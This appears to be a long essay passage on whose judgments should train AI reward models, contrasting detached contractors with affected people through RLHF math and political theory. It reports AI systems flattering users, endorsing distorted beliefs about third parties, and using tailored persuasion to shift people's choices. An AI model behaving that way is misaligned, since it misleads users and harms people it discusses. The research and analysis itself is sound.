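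The researchers distinguished three things a reply can do. It can soothe the user, for instance by telling the one in the birthday quarrel that her hurt is understandable. It can reframe the situation, by suggesting that her sister may have had a reason for pulling out. It can endorse the user's view, by agreeing that the sister is selfish. A reply that endorses the user's view can sound as kind as one that only soothes.

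Two clinically trained raters from a university counseling program marked what they saw in 60 of the replies. Ninety-four ordinary adults did the same for 90 replies, including those 60, with about three people rating each reply. The table shows how often a majority of the ordinary raters marked something that both clinical raters had marked, and how often they correctly left it unmarked when it was absent.

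| Behavior | Noticed when present | Left unmarked when absent |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 59% |
| Reframing | 67% | 80% |
| Endorsing | 60% | 86% |

The endorsement figure represents 18 of 30 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 75 percent. Ordinary raters also found the replies about equally helpful, giving the friend's 2.87 out of 4 and the therapist's 2.78. Yet in the full set of about 9,000 replies, the friend's agreed with the user's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often than the therapist's. Contractors who choose the more helpful reply would do little to discourage this agreement.

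The clinical raters are an imperfect standard, however. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.80 for soothing but only 0.40 for endorsing the user's view. Endorsement isn't always a mistake, since a user's sister, for example, may really have treated her badly. The study measured whether people noticed endorsement but didn't follow anyone to see whether it did harm.

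Despite the paper's title, its ordinary raters were reading strangers' posts, so the results show what outsiders miss. The people who wrote the posts might notice more, because they know which parts of their account are doubtful, or less, because a reply that agrees with them will seem accurate. The clinical raters' advantage came from training, not from any stake in the answer.

Even when users notice that an AI has influenced them, their ratings of it may not change. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three stocks as investments, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance, and the evidence supported several rankings equally well. When the AI tailored its arguments to the person's background and values, 59 percent reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35 percent when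 it didn't. People felt more influenced by the tailored arguments, but their ratings of the AI's quality, correctness and trustworthiness did not detectably change.

### Asking the same users again

None of these studies had users rate an answer when they received it and again after living with the result. Ibrahim and colleagues followed the same people for three weeks, but participants rated a new conversation in each session.

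Rahman and colleagues cite a survey by the personal finance company NerdWallet in which nearly a third of Americans who had followed AI financial advice said it had hurt their finances. These people judged the advice after bearing its consequences, but we don't know what they thought of it at first, so we can't tell whether they had liked it and then regretted it.

A later judgment also isn't always fairer, because sound advice can turn out badly. Suppose suggesting a phone call repairs 80 percent of quarrels like the sisters', and drafting a cold message repairs 40 percent. If users judge only by the result, a fifth of those who made the call will say they got bad advice. Those ratings would be unfair to the assistant, but averaged over many users, the phone call would still be rated higher than the cold message. On the evening of the quarrel, users might rate the cold message higher.

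### The person the advice is about

None of these studies asked affected third parties, such as the sister in the birthday quarrel, what they thought of the AI's answers, though much of the advice was about them. In the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged for distorted beliefs, the beliefs were most often about what someone else was thinking or feeling. In those flagged for distorted value judgments, Claude most often judged a person in the user's life, with words like "toxic" or "narcissistic", and that person had no chance to correct the account.

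Cheng and colleagues' results suggest how AI advice about a conflict might affect the other person involved. Their flattering AI was less likely than their critical one to mention that person or consider their point of view. In letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75 percent of those who had received critical answers apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received flattering ones. The participants who received flattering answers had rated the AI's advice more highly. Someone waiting for an apology would probably have rated it lower, but nobody on the other side of a conflict read the letters.

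Researchers would also find it harder to get ratings from the person a user discussed than from the user. If a user asked an AI about her sister, researchers couldn't show the sister the answer without revealing that the user had discussed her, and perhaps what the user had said. The sister's rating might then partly reflect how she felt about finding out.

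## What a reward model learns from detached raters

When an assistant learns only from contractors' ratings, its behavior doesn't change if the people its answers affect disagree with those ratings. An invented pair of answers can illustrate how this happens and how large the effect can become.

In one DisaBench prompt, someone who feels unsafe leaving home asks for a list of everything that could go wrong. Suppose answer A gives the full list, while answer B names a few realistic risks and asks what worries the person most. Suppose also that 70 percent of detached raters prefer A because it does what the user asked, but only 35 percent of people who live with such a fear prefer it. The judgment gap, affected people minus detached raters, is then −35 percentage points.

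### From a gap to a score

If detached raters supply all the labels, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put A ahead by ln(0.70/0.30), or 0.85. If affected people supplied them all, B would be ahead by 0.62. A developer who mixes the two groups gets something in between. When affected people supply a share f of the labels, the share of labels that favor A is

p = 0.70 × (1 − f) + 0.35 × f

and A's lead is ln(p / (1 − p)). With 5 percent of the labels from affected people, p is 68.25 percent and A still leads by 0.77. The order reverses only when they supply more than 57 percent. Even if every affected person preferred B, they would need to supply 29 percent. Adding a few affected people to a large pool of contractors therefore changes very little.

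Some developers first reduce several raters' labels to a majority verdict, which gives the minority even less weight. With panels of three detached raters, A wins 78 percent of the verdicts and its lead grows from 0.85 to 1.29.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version of this result in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. On average, a model fitted to pooled labels benefits or harms people exactly as much as one that answers each question by copying a randomly chosen rater's answer. The proof assumes that the mix of questions is the same in use as in training, and that the model's features capture what people care about. Under those conditions, whoever recruits the raters also decides whose preferences count.

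Changing who rates a model's answers can change the model. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender, then trained seven models on ratings from different groups. Men rated the answers as 18 percent less toxic than women did, and models trained on men's ratings improved 3.4 percentage points less on toxicity than those trained on women's. Training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than training on the majority verdict. The study compared demographic groups rather than affected and detached people, and members of the same group often disagreed.

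### How optimization enlarges a small lead

Training the assistant on these scores can turn a modest lead into near certainty. Liu and colleagues give a formula for the model that best meets the standard RLHF objective. For two answers, it reduces to

odds of A over B after training = odds before training × exp((r_A − r_B) / τ)

where τ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either answer and τ is 0.1. Dividing A's lead by 0.1 multiplies it by ten, so the trained model prefers A by (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1.

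| Labels from affected people | Labels that favor A | A's lead in score | Odds of A to B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.85 | 4,800 to 1 |
| 5% | 68.25% | 0.77 | 2,100 to 1 |
| 20% | 63% | 0.53 | 205 to 1 |
| 50% | 52.5% | 0.10 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 60% | 49% | −0.04 | 1 to 1.5 |
| 100% | 35% | −0.62 | 1 to 490 |

Thirty percent of detached raters and 65 percent of affected people preferred B, but the assistant in the top row would almost never write it.

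These odds depend heavily on τ. At τ = 1, the trained model would write A 70 percent of the time, matching the detached raters. At τ = 0.5, it would write A 84 percent of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that without any penalty, the model always gives the highest-scoring answer and ignores minority preferences. But a heavier penalty also keeps the trained model closer to the starting model. If the starting model wrote A only 1 percent of the time, the trained one would write it about 2 percent of the time at τ = 1, even though most raters prefer it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) warns that a very lopsided starting model can eliminate an opinion in this way.

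Real training also only approximates the ideal ratio of 4,800 to 1, because a reward model that scores a huge variety of answers won't fit each pair exactly, and developers may stop training before the assistant reaches the optimum.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training makes a behavior more common. The paper studies agreement with a user's false beliefs, but the same mathematics applies to any behavior that raters favor. Roughly, the behavior has to be more common among the starting model's highest-scoring answers than among its answers overall. If the starting model almost never behaves that way, there is little to amplify. In the paper's experiments, the difference in reward between answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected them predicted whether the model would come to agree more or less often.

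Average scores can be a poor guide to whether training will increase flattery. Suppose 90 percent of flattering answers score 0 and 10 percent score 2, for an average of 0.2, while every frank answer scores 0.5. If the starting model writes both kinds equally often, gentle training (τ = 2) reduces flattery to 48 percent of answers. Stronger training (τ = 0.5) raises it to 70 percent, because the few flattering answers that score 2 become much more probable.

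Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by generating several answers and keeping the one that scores highest. Suppose a model writes A and B equally often, and the reward model scores A higher. With ten answers, B is kept only if all ten are B, which happens once in 1,024 times. The size of A's lead makes no difference, so a mixture of raters that favored A by 52.5 to 47.5 would give the same result as one that favored it unanimously.

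But a reward model doesn't necessarily amplify every behavior that users like. The one Sharma and colleagues tested showed no strong preference for disempowering replies.

### Why more labels don't close the gap

With 100 labels from detached raters, chance could easily put the share that prefers A anywhere between 61 and 79 percent. With 10,000 labels, the range narrows to between 69 and 71. More labels reduce this noise, but they don't reduce the bias from using detached raters to estimate what affected people prefer. That estimate, 70 percent, is 35 points too high. If we combine the two errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, a hundred times as many labels reduces the typical total error only from 35.3 points to 35.0.

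Developers usually test a reward model on labels held out from training, but this test can't reveal the bias if those labels come from the same pool of raters. A reward model that gives A a 70 percent chance of being preferred has an average penalty (log loss) of 0.61 on the held-out labels, the lowest possible. On affected people's labels, its penalty would be 0.91, worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving every option a 50 percent chance. A reward model that matched affected people's preferences would predict only 30 percent of the held-out labels correctly, so the developer would probably discard it.

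Trying to account for differences between raters can make this worse. According to Liu and colleagues, researchers often give each rater a reliability value based on how closely their choices follow the shared scores. If most raters are detached, the shared scores will favor A. An affected person who consistently chooses B would then seem unreliable, and the method would give their labels less weight.

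### What the detached raters' own labels measure

So far, the example has assumed that detached raters report what they really think. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the ratings people gave to nearly identical material and found that many were inconsistent. Filtering out inconsistent raters flipped 18.6 percent of majority harm verdicts. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot answers, the typical rater's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of the nearly identical pairs. One person rated the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, another person gave a harm score of 100 to one request for help disabling a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a nearly identical request.

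The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters scored content 13.19 points more harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the less consistent half. Inconsistency therefore doesn't average out as random noise would, and a pool that includes both halves leans toward permissive verdicts however many labels it supplies. Some of this link could be arithmetic, since a rater who gives almost everything a high score has less room to contradict themselves.

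Age, politics and other traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't easily avoid it by choosing which raters to hire. It's also unknown whether filtering out inconsistent raters produces a better reward model. Filtering wouldn't remove a judgment gap, because a rater can consistently read "helpful" as "thorough" while an affected person reads it as "calming". Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks can't detect such differences in interpretation.

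Contractors' working conditions might be another source of bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that raters under prolonged strain start to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. If a fifth of the labels come from strained raters, and those raters choose the comforting answer 15 percentage points more often than usual, an even split becomes 53 to 47. That gives the comforting answer a reward lead of 0.12. With τ at 0.1 and a starting model that gives either answer equally often, the assistant would write the comforting answer 77 percent of the time.

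Shared conditions could also make a large workforce less informative than it appears. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between judgments within a group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the estimates less certain but doesn't change the average shift toward comforting answers.

All these figures are illustrations. Nobody has measured whether strain changes preference labels, and most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, where workers see violent and abusive material all day. The proposal is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. It predicts, for example, that raters will favor validating answers more as their exposure to distressing content grows, and that affected models will become more validating mainly in conversations about distress. Only companies with records of individual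 raters could test the first prediction.

If the hypothesis is right, an upset user and an exhausted contractor might both prefer the comforting answer, even though neither would want an assistant to learn from judgments made while upset or exhausted.

### Direction without intensity

Suppose now that developers collect a label from every affected person. They would still learn which answer each person preferred, but not how much it mattered. Imagine 100 people who will all get the same answer. Answer A saves 95 of them a little trouble, worth 1 unit each, but leads the other 5 into a mistake that costs them 30 each. If everyone votes for what is better for them, 95 percent prefer A. The total effect of choosing A is

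95 × 1 − 5 × 30 = −55

If each loss from the mistake were only 1 unit, the total would be +90, but the labels would be the same. A reward model fitted to them would put A ahead by 2.94 in both cases.

The Bradley-Terry model is supposed to recover strength of preference from how often people choose each answer. If people sometimes choose against their own interest, and do so less often when more is at stake, their choices carry some information about that strength. In the example, people who gain 1 from A would choose it 73 percent of the time, and people who lose 30 would practically always choose B. The share for A falls from 95 to 69 percent, so A still wins. People who stand to lose 5 already choose B more than 99 percent of the time, so their choices look almost the same as those of people who stand to lose 30.

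*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares the highest average benefit a model could give its users with what a trained model gives them in the worst case. RLHF fits one reward model to everyone's choices, as if they all came from a single "mythical" user. The possible loss grows with β, which measures how reliably people choose the answer that is better for them. When β is 10, no method that gets one comparison from each user can guarantee more than about a fifth of the best achievable average. RLHF can fall to about a tenth, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model can push that share far lower.

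Nash learning, an alternative, achieves the one-fifth guarantee. It finds a model whose answers would not lose a vote against any other model's. But when there are only two answers, it also produces the one the majority prefers, so it wouldn't help the five people in the example.

It is less clear how often real disagreements involve a small group with very strong preferences and a mildly interested majority that opposes them. Wojtowicz and colleagues generally did not find this pattern in people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. However, they estimated the strength of each person's preferences from that person's choices, which stop being informative about strength when losses are large. In the chatbot data, from 2,387 raters, some people would have been better off if the model had chosen at random than under RLHF.

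Developers could instead ask people how much an answer matters. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that no method using only better-or-worse labels can always identify the model a developer would prefer. With such labels, correcting a dangerous medical error counts the same as fixing a spelling mistake. For more than 25,000 comparisons, Whitfill and Slocum asked raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, which took only 6 to 10 percent longer than an ordinary comparison. The value was high (6.34) in one case where the worse answer was just an error message, and low (0.13) in another where both answers were accurate but one was better written.

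Nobody actually paid, and these raters were judging for a developer rather than for themselves. Whitfill and Slocum also suggest dividing each person's amounts by how much those amounts vary, so that raters who name large sums don't dominate. This would make sense for detached raters, but for affected people it could remove the difference the question was meant to capture, because someone with a lot at stake in every answer would end up with the same range of values as someone with very little.

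### Averaging over what the data leave out

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a person's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. A rater's stake is one example, as are their identity, mood and reading of the instructions. The paper proves that when all pairs of answers are equally common in the data, the usual fitting procedure ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over the answers it could face.

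The birthday quarrel can illustrate how this differs from majority rule if we add a third option, in which the assistant refuses to get involved. Suppose users supply 60 percent of the labels and rank the cold message first, the phone call second and refusal last. People in the sister's position supply the other 40 percent and rank the phone call first, refusal second and the cold message last.

| Answer | Wins against cold message | Wins against phone call | Wins against refusal | Average |
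|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold message | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Phone call | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The phone call gets the highest fitted score, about 0.3 above the cold message, although 60 percent of raters prefer the cold message to the call. If the data did not include the third answer, refusal, the cold message would score highest.

The Borda count therefore slightly reflects how strongly raters prefer one answer to another, since the sisters' side put the cold message two places below the phone call instead of one. But it treats a slightly worse answer and a disastrous one alike if they come in the same position. The outcome also depends on which other answers the developer included.

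Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which the majority prevails. A company trains a college admissions assistant on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The assistant learns to mention the grants less, which is slightly more convenient for most students but seriously hurts those who need the money. Mentioning the grants would produce more benefit on average, but it ranks lower by Borda count.

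Preference learning can still rank answers by average benefit when hidden differences between raters affect every answer in the same random way. A judgment gap breaks this condition if people disagree about particular answers because those answers affect them differently. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

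Their method has the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, so that a wide range indicates disagreement. They tested it on a data set in which some raters had looked for helpful answers and others for harmless ones, and it detected the conflict without being told which raters were which. Using the low end of each range also cut the share of trick prompts for which the reward model preferred a harmful answer from 25 to 13 percent. But the method can detect the judgment gap only if the data include ratings from affected people. If detached raters supplied every label, the range would be narrow because they would agree with each other.

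### When raters have a reason to exaggerate

Letting affected people report how much they stand to gain or lose would solve the problem of the 95 and the 5 if everyone were honest. But once people know that larger numbers count for more, the 95 could each claim to gain 10, and A would win by 800. Detached raters gain nothing by exaggerating. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) says that raters become strategic once they understand how a developer combines their answers.

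Raters can manipulate plain comparisons too. In the quarrel example, the users want the cold message, but it loses under honest voting because everyone ranks the phone call above refusal. If the users pretend to prefer refusal to the phone call, while answering honestly about the cold message, the phone call's average falls from 70 to 40 percent, refusal's rises to 50, and the cold message wins with 60.

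Wojtowicz and colleagues show that such a lie stops helping the user if each comparison is settled only by votes on that comparison. A user who votes for refusal over the phone call then gains nothing elsewhere and may get refusals when those are the only two options. In their model, RLHF has this property when raters always choose what they prefer. But their model settles each choice between two answers separately, while using a reward model to search many answers for the highest score is closer to the example with three. Counting only which answer raters prefer, and not how strongly, also brings back the original problem, because it prevents them from reporting a real loss of 30 as well as from exaggerating.

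*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies the conflict between honesty and good results. A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences. The paper proves that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof, and that with one of them a single dishonest rater can ruin the result for everyone. In the paper's example, the rater pretends to care strongly about a feature of the answers that doesn't matter to anyone.

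Without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k raters can guarantee at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit, or 1 percent with 100 raters. The proof relies on a classic theorem about voting, which implies that such a method must either always obey one particular rater or always choose between the same two options.

The paper therefore proposes a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much each rater values qualities such as warmth or detail, then takes the median of each weight across raters, with a cautious allowance for uncertainty. Suppose five raters give warmth weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. If the last rater claims 100 instead, the mean rises from 4 to 22 but the median stays at 3.

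However, the median, like a simple vote, can miss a minority's much stronger preference. If 95 people give answer A a weight of +1 and 5 people give it −30, the mean is −0.55 and correctly favors B, while the median is +1 and favors A. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that their method approaches the best average result as the number of raters and labels grows, but only under assumptions that must exclude populations as lopsided as this one. The method also needs enough varied labels from each person to estimate that person's weights, which occasional clicks on a thumbs-up button wouldn't provide.

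Developers could pay people for honesty instead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes for questions with no known right answer, including some that reward raters for agreeing with each other. Paying for agreement would be a poor way to hear from a minority. If affected people supplied 5 percent of the labels in the first example, a rater who preferred B would still earn more by choosing A, because another rater would choose A 68 percent of the time.

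*Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that contracts and test questions are impractical with anonymous users. It proposes showing users answers from a stronger and a weaker model, then trusting them more if they prefer the stronger model's answers. This could catch users who click carelessly. But if the developer used detached raters to decide which model was stronger, affected users who disagreed with those raters would again look like bad raters.

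These papers show that raters can gain by misreporting, but they don't measure how often raters do it. An individual user's click is one of millions, so misreporting would rarely be worth the trouble. An organized group or a small panel of affected people would have more influence and so more reason to misreport. People can also overstate their case without meaning to. The students who played the motorcyclist or the driver seem to have believed that their own side deserved more, and a method that removes the incentive to misreport would still pass that belief on to the model unchanged.

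## Whose judgment a training signal should follow

Even if nobody could manipulate a training method, developers would still have to choose whose judgments to train on. To justify their choice, they could argue that detached raters are impartial, or that affected people know the consequences and have a right to influence them.

### The case for detached raters

The argument for detached raters has three premises:

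1. A stake biases people's judgment.
2. Detached raters have no stake in the behavior they judge.
3. Judgments without that bias are a better guide for training.

The experiments on self-serving bias support the first premise. But a stake can also make people careful, and contractors don't live with the results of their mistakes. A contractor who picks the cold message in the birthday quarrel doesn't risk losing a sister, so they have less reason to read the conversation carefully. A defender of detached raters can reply that carelessness does less damage than bias, because random clicks only shrink a majority, while people who share a stake tend to err in the same direction and can reverse it.

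Contractors with no stake may still have loyalties that bias their judgment. In the experiment by Aguiar and colleagues, some people with nothing to gain favored those who shared their arbitrary starting amount. A contractor who rents a home might similarly side with tenants. Developers can recruit contractors from many backgrounds so that their loyalties partly offset one another.

The economist Amartya Sen also values outsiders for what they add to a debate. Bréban and Gilardone (2020) explain in *A missing touch of Adam Smith in Amartya Sen's account* that Adam Smith's impartial spectator was an imagined observer whom people consult about their own conduct. Sen's spectators are real outsiders whose views can lead a community to question its shared beliefs. Contractors are also real outsiders, but their clicks on "A much better" don't give anyone a reason to reconsider those beliefs.

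The third premise is the weakest, because an unbiased judgment can still be badly wrong. An affected person who overstates a harm by a fifth is closer to the truth than an outsider who notices only half of it. Developers can give contractors more facts, which helped Konow's spectators, but some knowledge comes only from experience. The argument for detached raters therefore works best when two sides have opposed interests and the relevant facts can be stated briefly.

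### The case for affected people

The argument for affected people combines two reasons, either of which might be enough on its own:

1. People who bear the consequences know them best.
2. People who bear the consequences have a claim to a say.
3. That knowledge or that claim is enough for their judgment to govern.

In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) examine whether affected people or experts in ethics should decide what an AI may do. They point out that "people know best what is good for them" could be a claim about people in general or about a particular case. Users may generally know better than strangers what helps them, but the user in the birthday quarrel may be an exception that evening, and a month later she may reject the judgment she made then. Those who favor letting affected people decide can answer that developers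 should ask her again and let her later judgment correct the earlier one.

Asking more people helps only if each is likely to be right. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority of a large group is almost certainly right if its members judge independently and each is right more often than not. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time if each voter has a 60 percent chance of being right, but only about 2 percent of the time if each has a 40 percent chance. Angry users who share a bias could each be wrong more often than not, and so could contractors who all lack the same fact. Steingrüber and Baum add that the theorem assumes there is a correct answer, which is a problem for people who want a vote because they doubt that a correct answer exists.

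### Who counts as affected

A claim to a say in a decision usually rests on the all-affected principle, that everyone the decision affects should be able to influence it, whether or not they know best. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim of Roman law, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all." The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the modern version in 1970 with governments in mind, but many theorists now apply it to companies too. *The Right to AI* (2025) makes a similar argument about AI systems that influence who gets a loan or a university place.

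One objection is that a widely used model may affect nearly everyone. In a 2007 article, the philosopher Robert Goodin argued that the all-affected principle does extend that far. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, explains the reasoning, which also applies to an AI company. Suppose the company must choose between improving its assistant's medical answers and its legal ones, and only the people whom the decision actually affects may vote. Patients may vote if the company chooses medicine, and people with legal problems may vote if it chooses law, so nobody can tell who the voters are until the vote is over.

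Including everyone whom any of the options could affect would make the group very large, because the company could also spend the money on something else, which would affect other people. Goodin concluded that, ideally, nearly everyone on earth would have a vote on nearly every decision, wherever it was made. He admitted that this is impractical and proposed looking for the closest workable approximation. Lagerspetz objects that theorists wanted to use the principle to decide where to draw boundaries, which they can't do on Goodin's reading.

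A large pool of contractors with a slight shared preference could outvote the people affected. Goodin saw no harm in including too many people, because those with no interest in a decision would vote at random and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz imagines 1,000 affected people voting alongside a million unaffected ones. If the million voted at random, one side would typically lead by something like 1,000 votes, so 1,000 affected people who all agreed would win only about 84 percent of the time. If each of the million had a 50.1 percent chance of voting against them, they would win only about 16 percent of the time. Lagerspetz expects such leanings, since people often vote on prejudice or trivial interests.

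### Votes in proportion to the stakes

In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) propose giving people more votes on decisions that affect them more. They imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters a great deal to a different person, who supports it, and very little to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one. If the person most affected by each proposal has 10 votes on it and the others have 3 each (the numbers are invented), all three pass by 10 to 6, and everyone gets what matters most to them.

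This answers much of the worry that a model affects nearly everyone, because a stranger's tiny interest in the sisters' quarrel would get almost no weight. But someone has to measure the stakes, and people can exaggerate them. Lagerspetz adds that political disputes are often about who is affected and how much. Swedish and Finnish local elections once gave voters between 1 and 100 votes depending on how much tax they paid. Supporters defended such systems partly by arguing that public decisions affected wealthier people more.

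Goodin and Tanasoca instead propose giving everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. That would discourage people from exaggerating how much a decision affects them, since votes used on one decision couldn't be used on another. However, someone seriously affected by many decisions would have less say in each.

Training complicates all of these schemes because a user's rating mostly affects other people. Her own conversation is over, and her rating changes how the assistant will answer strangers, in whose disputes she has no more stake than a contractor does. Under the all-affected principle, she has little claim to govern those answers. She can speak for the strangers only if her judgment resembles theirs or they have reason to accept her as their representative.

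### A say without a vote

People affected by a decision can have a claim to be heard without being entitled to make the decision themselves. In a chapter of *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (Bowman, 2022), the political theorist David Miller points out that job candidates have a lot at stake in an appointment, but nobody thinks they should join the selection committee. The committee owes them fair consideration. Lagerspetz defends a similar right to be heard, which can include a right to complain, appeal or have a decision reconsidered. An AI company could offer affected people these rights without letting their ratings determine what the model learns.

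A company could also listen politely and change nothing, so people may need more than a hearing when they can't escape its decisions. Miller thinks people have a stronger claim to take part when a government can force its rules on them. Steingrüber and Baum ask whether an AI can coerce its users in a similar way. They argue that an assistant that refuses to help someone buy meat restricts that person's freedom only if there is no easy alternative, such as using another assistant or walking to the shop. Competition between differently trained assistants would therefore weaken users' claim to control any one of them. It would weaken the claims of affected third parties much less, because someone like the sister can't avoid the cold message by switching to another assistant.

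Affected people also disagree with each other. A vote can settle the disagreement, but *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that the majority's principles would then govern the model even when its user had rejected them. The paper raises this problem in discussing Collective Constitutional AI, a project in which members of the public helped choose principles for one of Anthropic's models. Coyne observes that losing a vote is easier to accept when there are many votes and everyone wins some of them, but this offers little reassurance to a group that would lose every time.

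### Three roles for raters

People who defend detached raters and people who defend affected ones can easily misunderstand each other. A rater's impartiality or knowledge is a reason to believe their judgment, while their claim to have a say is a reason to act on it even if it may be mistaken. Coyne's distinction between three roles for raters helps separate these reasons.

Raters can extend the designers' judgment by trying to answer as the designers would. OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning InstructGPT, an early model, to their own preferences, and they tended to reject raters who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. Raters can instead supply evidence about a fact or what a community believes. Coyne puts early work at Anthropic in this category because the researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Raters can also exercise authority,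 like members of a small legislature, so that their choice counts because of who they are.

| Role of raters | What a judgment gap means | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | A labeling error | Find out which labels match what the designers want |
| Supplying evidence | A conflict of evidence | Weigh each group's judgment by how reliable it is |
| Exercising authority | A dispute about who may decide | Choose a decision procedure that people have reason to accept |

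When raters are supposed to apply the designers' judgment, either the contractors or the affected people could be making the error. If the designers want short answers and affected people prefer long ones, the affected people's labels are wrong by the designers' standard. If the designers want whatever affected people find helpful, the contractors' labels are wrong where they differ from those of affected people.

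When raters supply evidence, neither group automatically wins. Suppose affected people object to 90 percent of harmful answers, but also to 40 percent of harmless ones because their stake makes them quick to object. Outsiders object to 50 percent of harmful answers and 10 percent of harmless ones. If affected people object to an answer and outsiders don't, the odds that it is harmful change by a factor of

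(0.90 / 0.40) × (0.50 / 0.90) = 1.25

If harmful and harmless answers were equally likely to begin with, the probability of harm is now about 56 percent. But if outsiders recognize only 20 percent of harmful answers, their silence means less, and the probability rises to 67 percent. (This assumes that the two groups make their mistakes independently.)

When raters exercise authority, being more accurate doesn't entitle either group to decide. Coyne suggests that raters gain authority by being a random or representative sample of the population, and probably also need the designers' consent. Neither contractors hired for their skills nor the people an answer affects are such a sample, so a claim to authority for affected people needs a separate argument, such as the all-affected principle.

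Coyne warns that a company could claim to let the public decide while removing raters who disagree with its staff. The company would then seem to have handed responsibility to the public while keeping control. He recommends judging each quality of an answer separately, from the role that suits it.

### A slur that a community has reclaimed

Suppose a gay man asks an assistant to edit a post in which he uses a slur for gay people affectionately. One answer keeps the word, and the other replaces it and adds a warning. Most contractors prefer the answer with the warning, while most gay raters prefer the one that keeps the word.

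Coyne treats offensiveness as a question about a community's standards, so raters supply evidence of what those standards are. Here the contractors' impartiality helps little, because their likely mistake comes from not knowing how gay people use the word with each other. Gay raters can provide better evidence, but they may disagree. In the study by Chance and colleagues, raters agreed about posts containing this kind of slur only slightly more than they would have by rating at random. Coyne therefore recommends recording what share of a community objects instead of a single verdict. If the community is divided, a developer could have the assistant keep the word when a user applies it to himself, but not introduce it on its own.

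If the question is who has the right to decide, using a representative sample of the public could let straight people outvote gay people about a word aimed at gay people. Coyne allows for giving minorities extra weight in such cases. Gay people have a strong claim to that extra weight here, since they suffer both if the assistant helps others insult them and if it censors them.

### A user who wants flattery

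Another user plans to put his savings into a café. He asks an assistant whether the plan is good, hoping for a yes, and gives a thumbs-up when the assistant calls it brilliant. An experienced restaurant owner would have told him that the rent is too high.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) asks whether an AI should do what a user intends or what is good for them. He distinguishes a person's revealed preferences from their ideal preferences and their interests. The user's thumbs-up reveals a preference for praise, but it is in his interest to keep his savings, and he would presumably prefer a frank answer if he knew about the rent.

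The praise pleases him only because he takes it for an honest assessment, so overruling him is less paternalistic than it might seem, even though the money is his. If he knew that the assistant would call any plan brilliant, its answer would be worth little to him. Respecting users' choices is a poor reason to mislead him, though it is a good reason to give a pep talk to someone who asks for one before a job interview, because she wants encouragement and knows that she is getting it.

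Coyne leaves open whether using raters in the wrong role helps to explain sycophancy, but in this case it plausibly would. The user has a good claim to decide how gently the assistant talks to him, but his enjoyment of an answer is poor evidence of whether the café plan is good. Detached raters who know the restaurant business could judge the plan better than he can. Ordinary contractors might not, especially if they also prefer agreeable answers. If half the savings belong to his wife, she is an affected third party, so his wish for praise can't settle the matter even if he understands what he is asking for.

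### An eviction letter

A landlord asks an AI assistant to draft a letter telling a tenant to leave. Only the landlord can rate the letter, because the tenant never sees the conversation and may not know that an AI wrote it. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) distinguishes an AI's "shareholders", such as its users and the company that makes it, from its "stakeholders", the people it affects. An AI can work exactly as designed and still serve one group at the other's expense.

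If landlords' ratings determined the training signal, the assistant might learn to write whatever frightened tenants into leaving fastest. If votes were weighted by stakes instead, tenants could block every eviction letter, including lawful ones to people who had threatened their neighbors, because a tenant who may lose a home will often have more at stake than a landlord who is owed rent. Like Miller's job candidates, tenants are owed fair consideration but not a veto.

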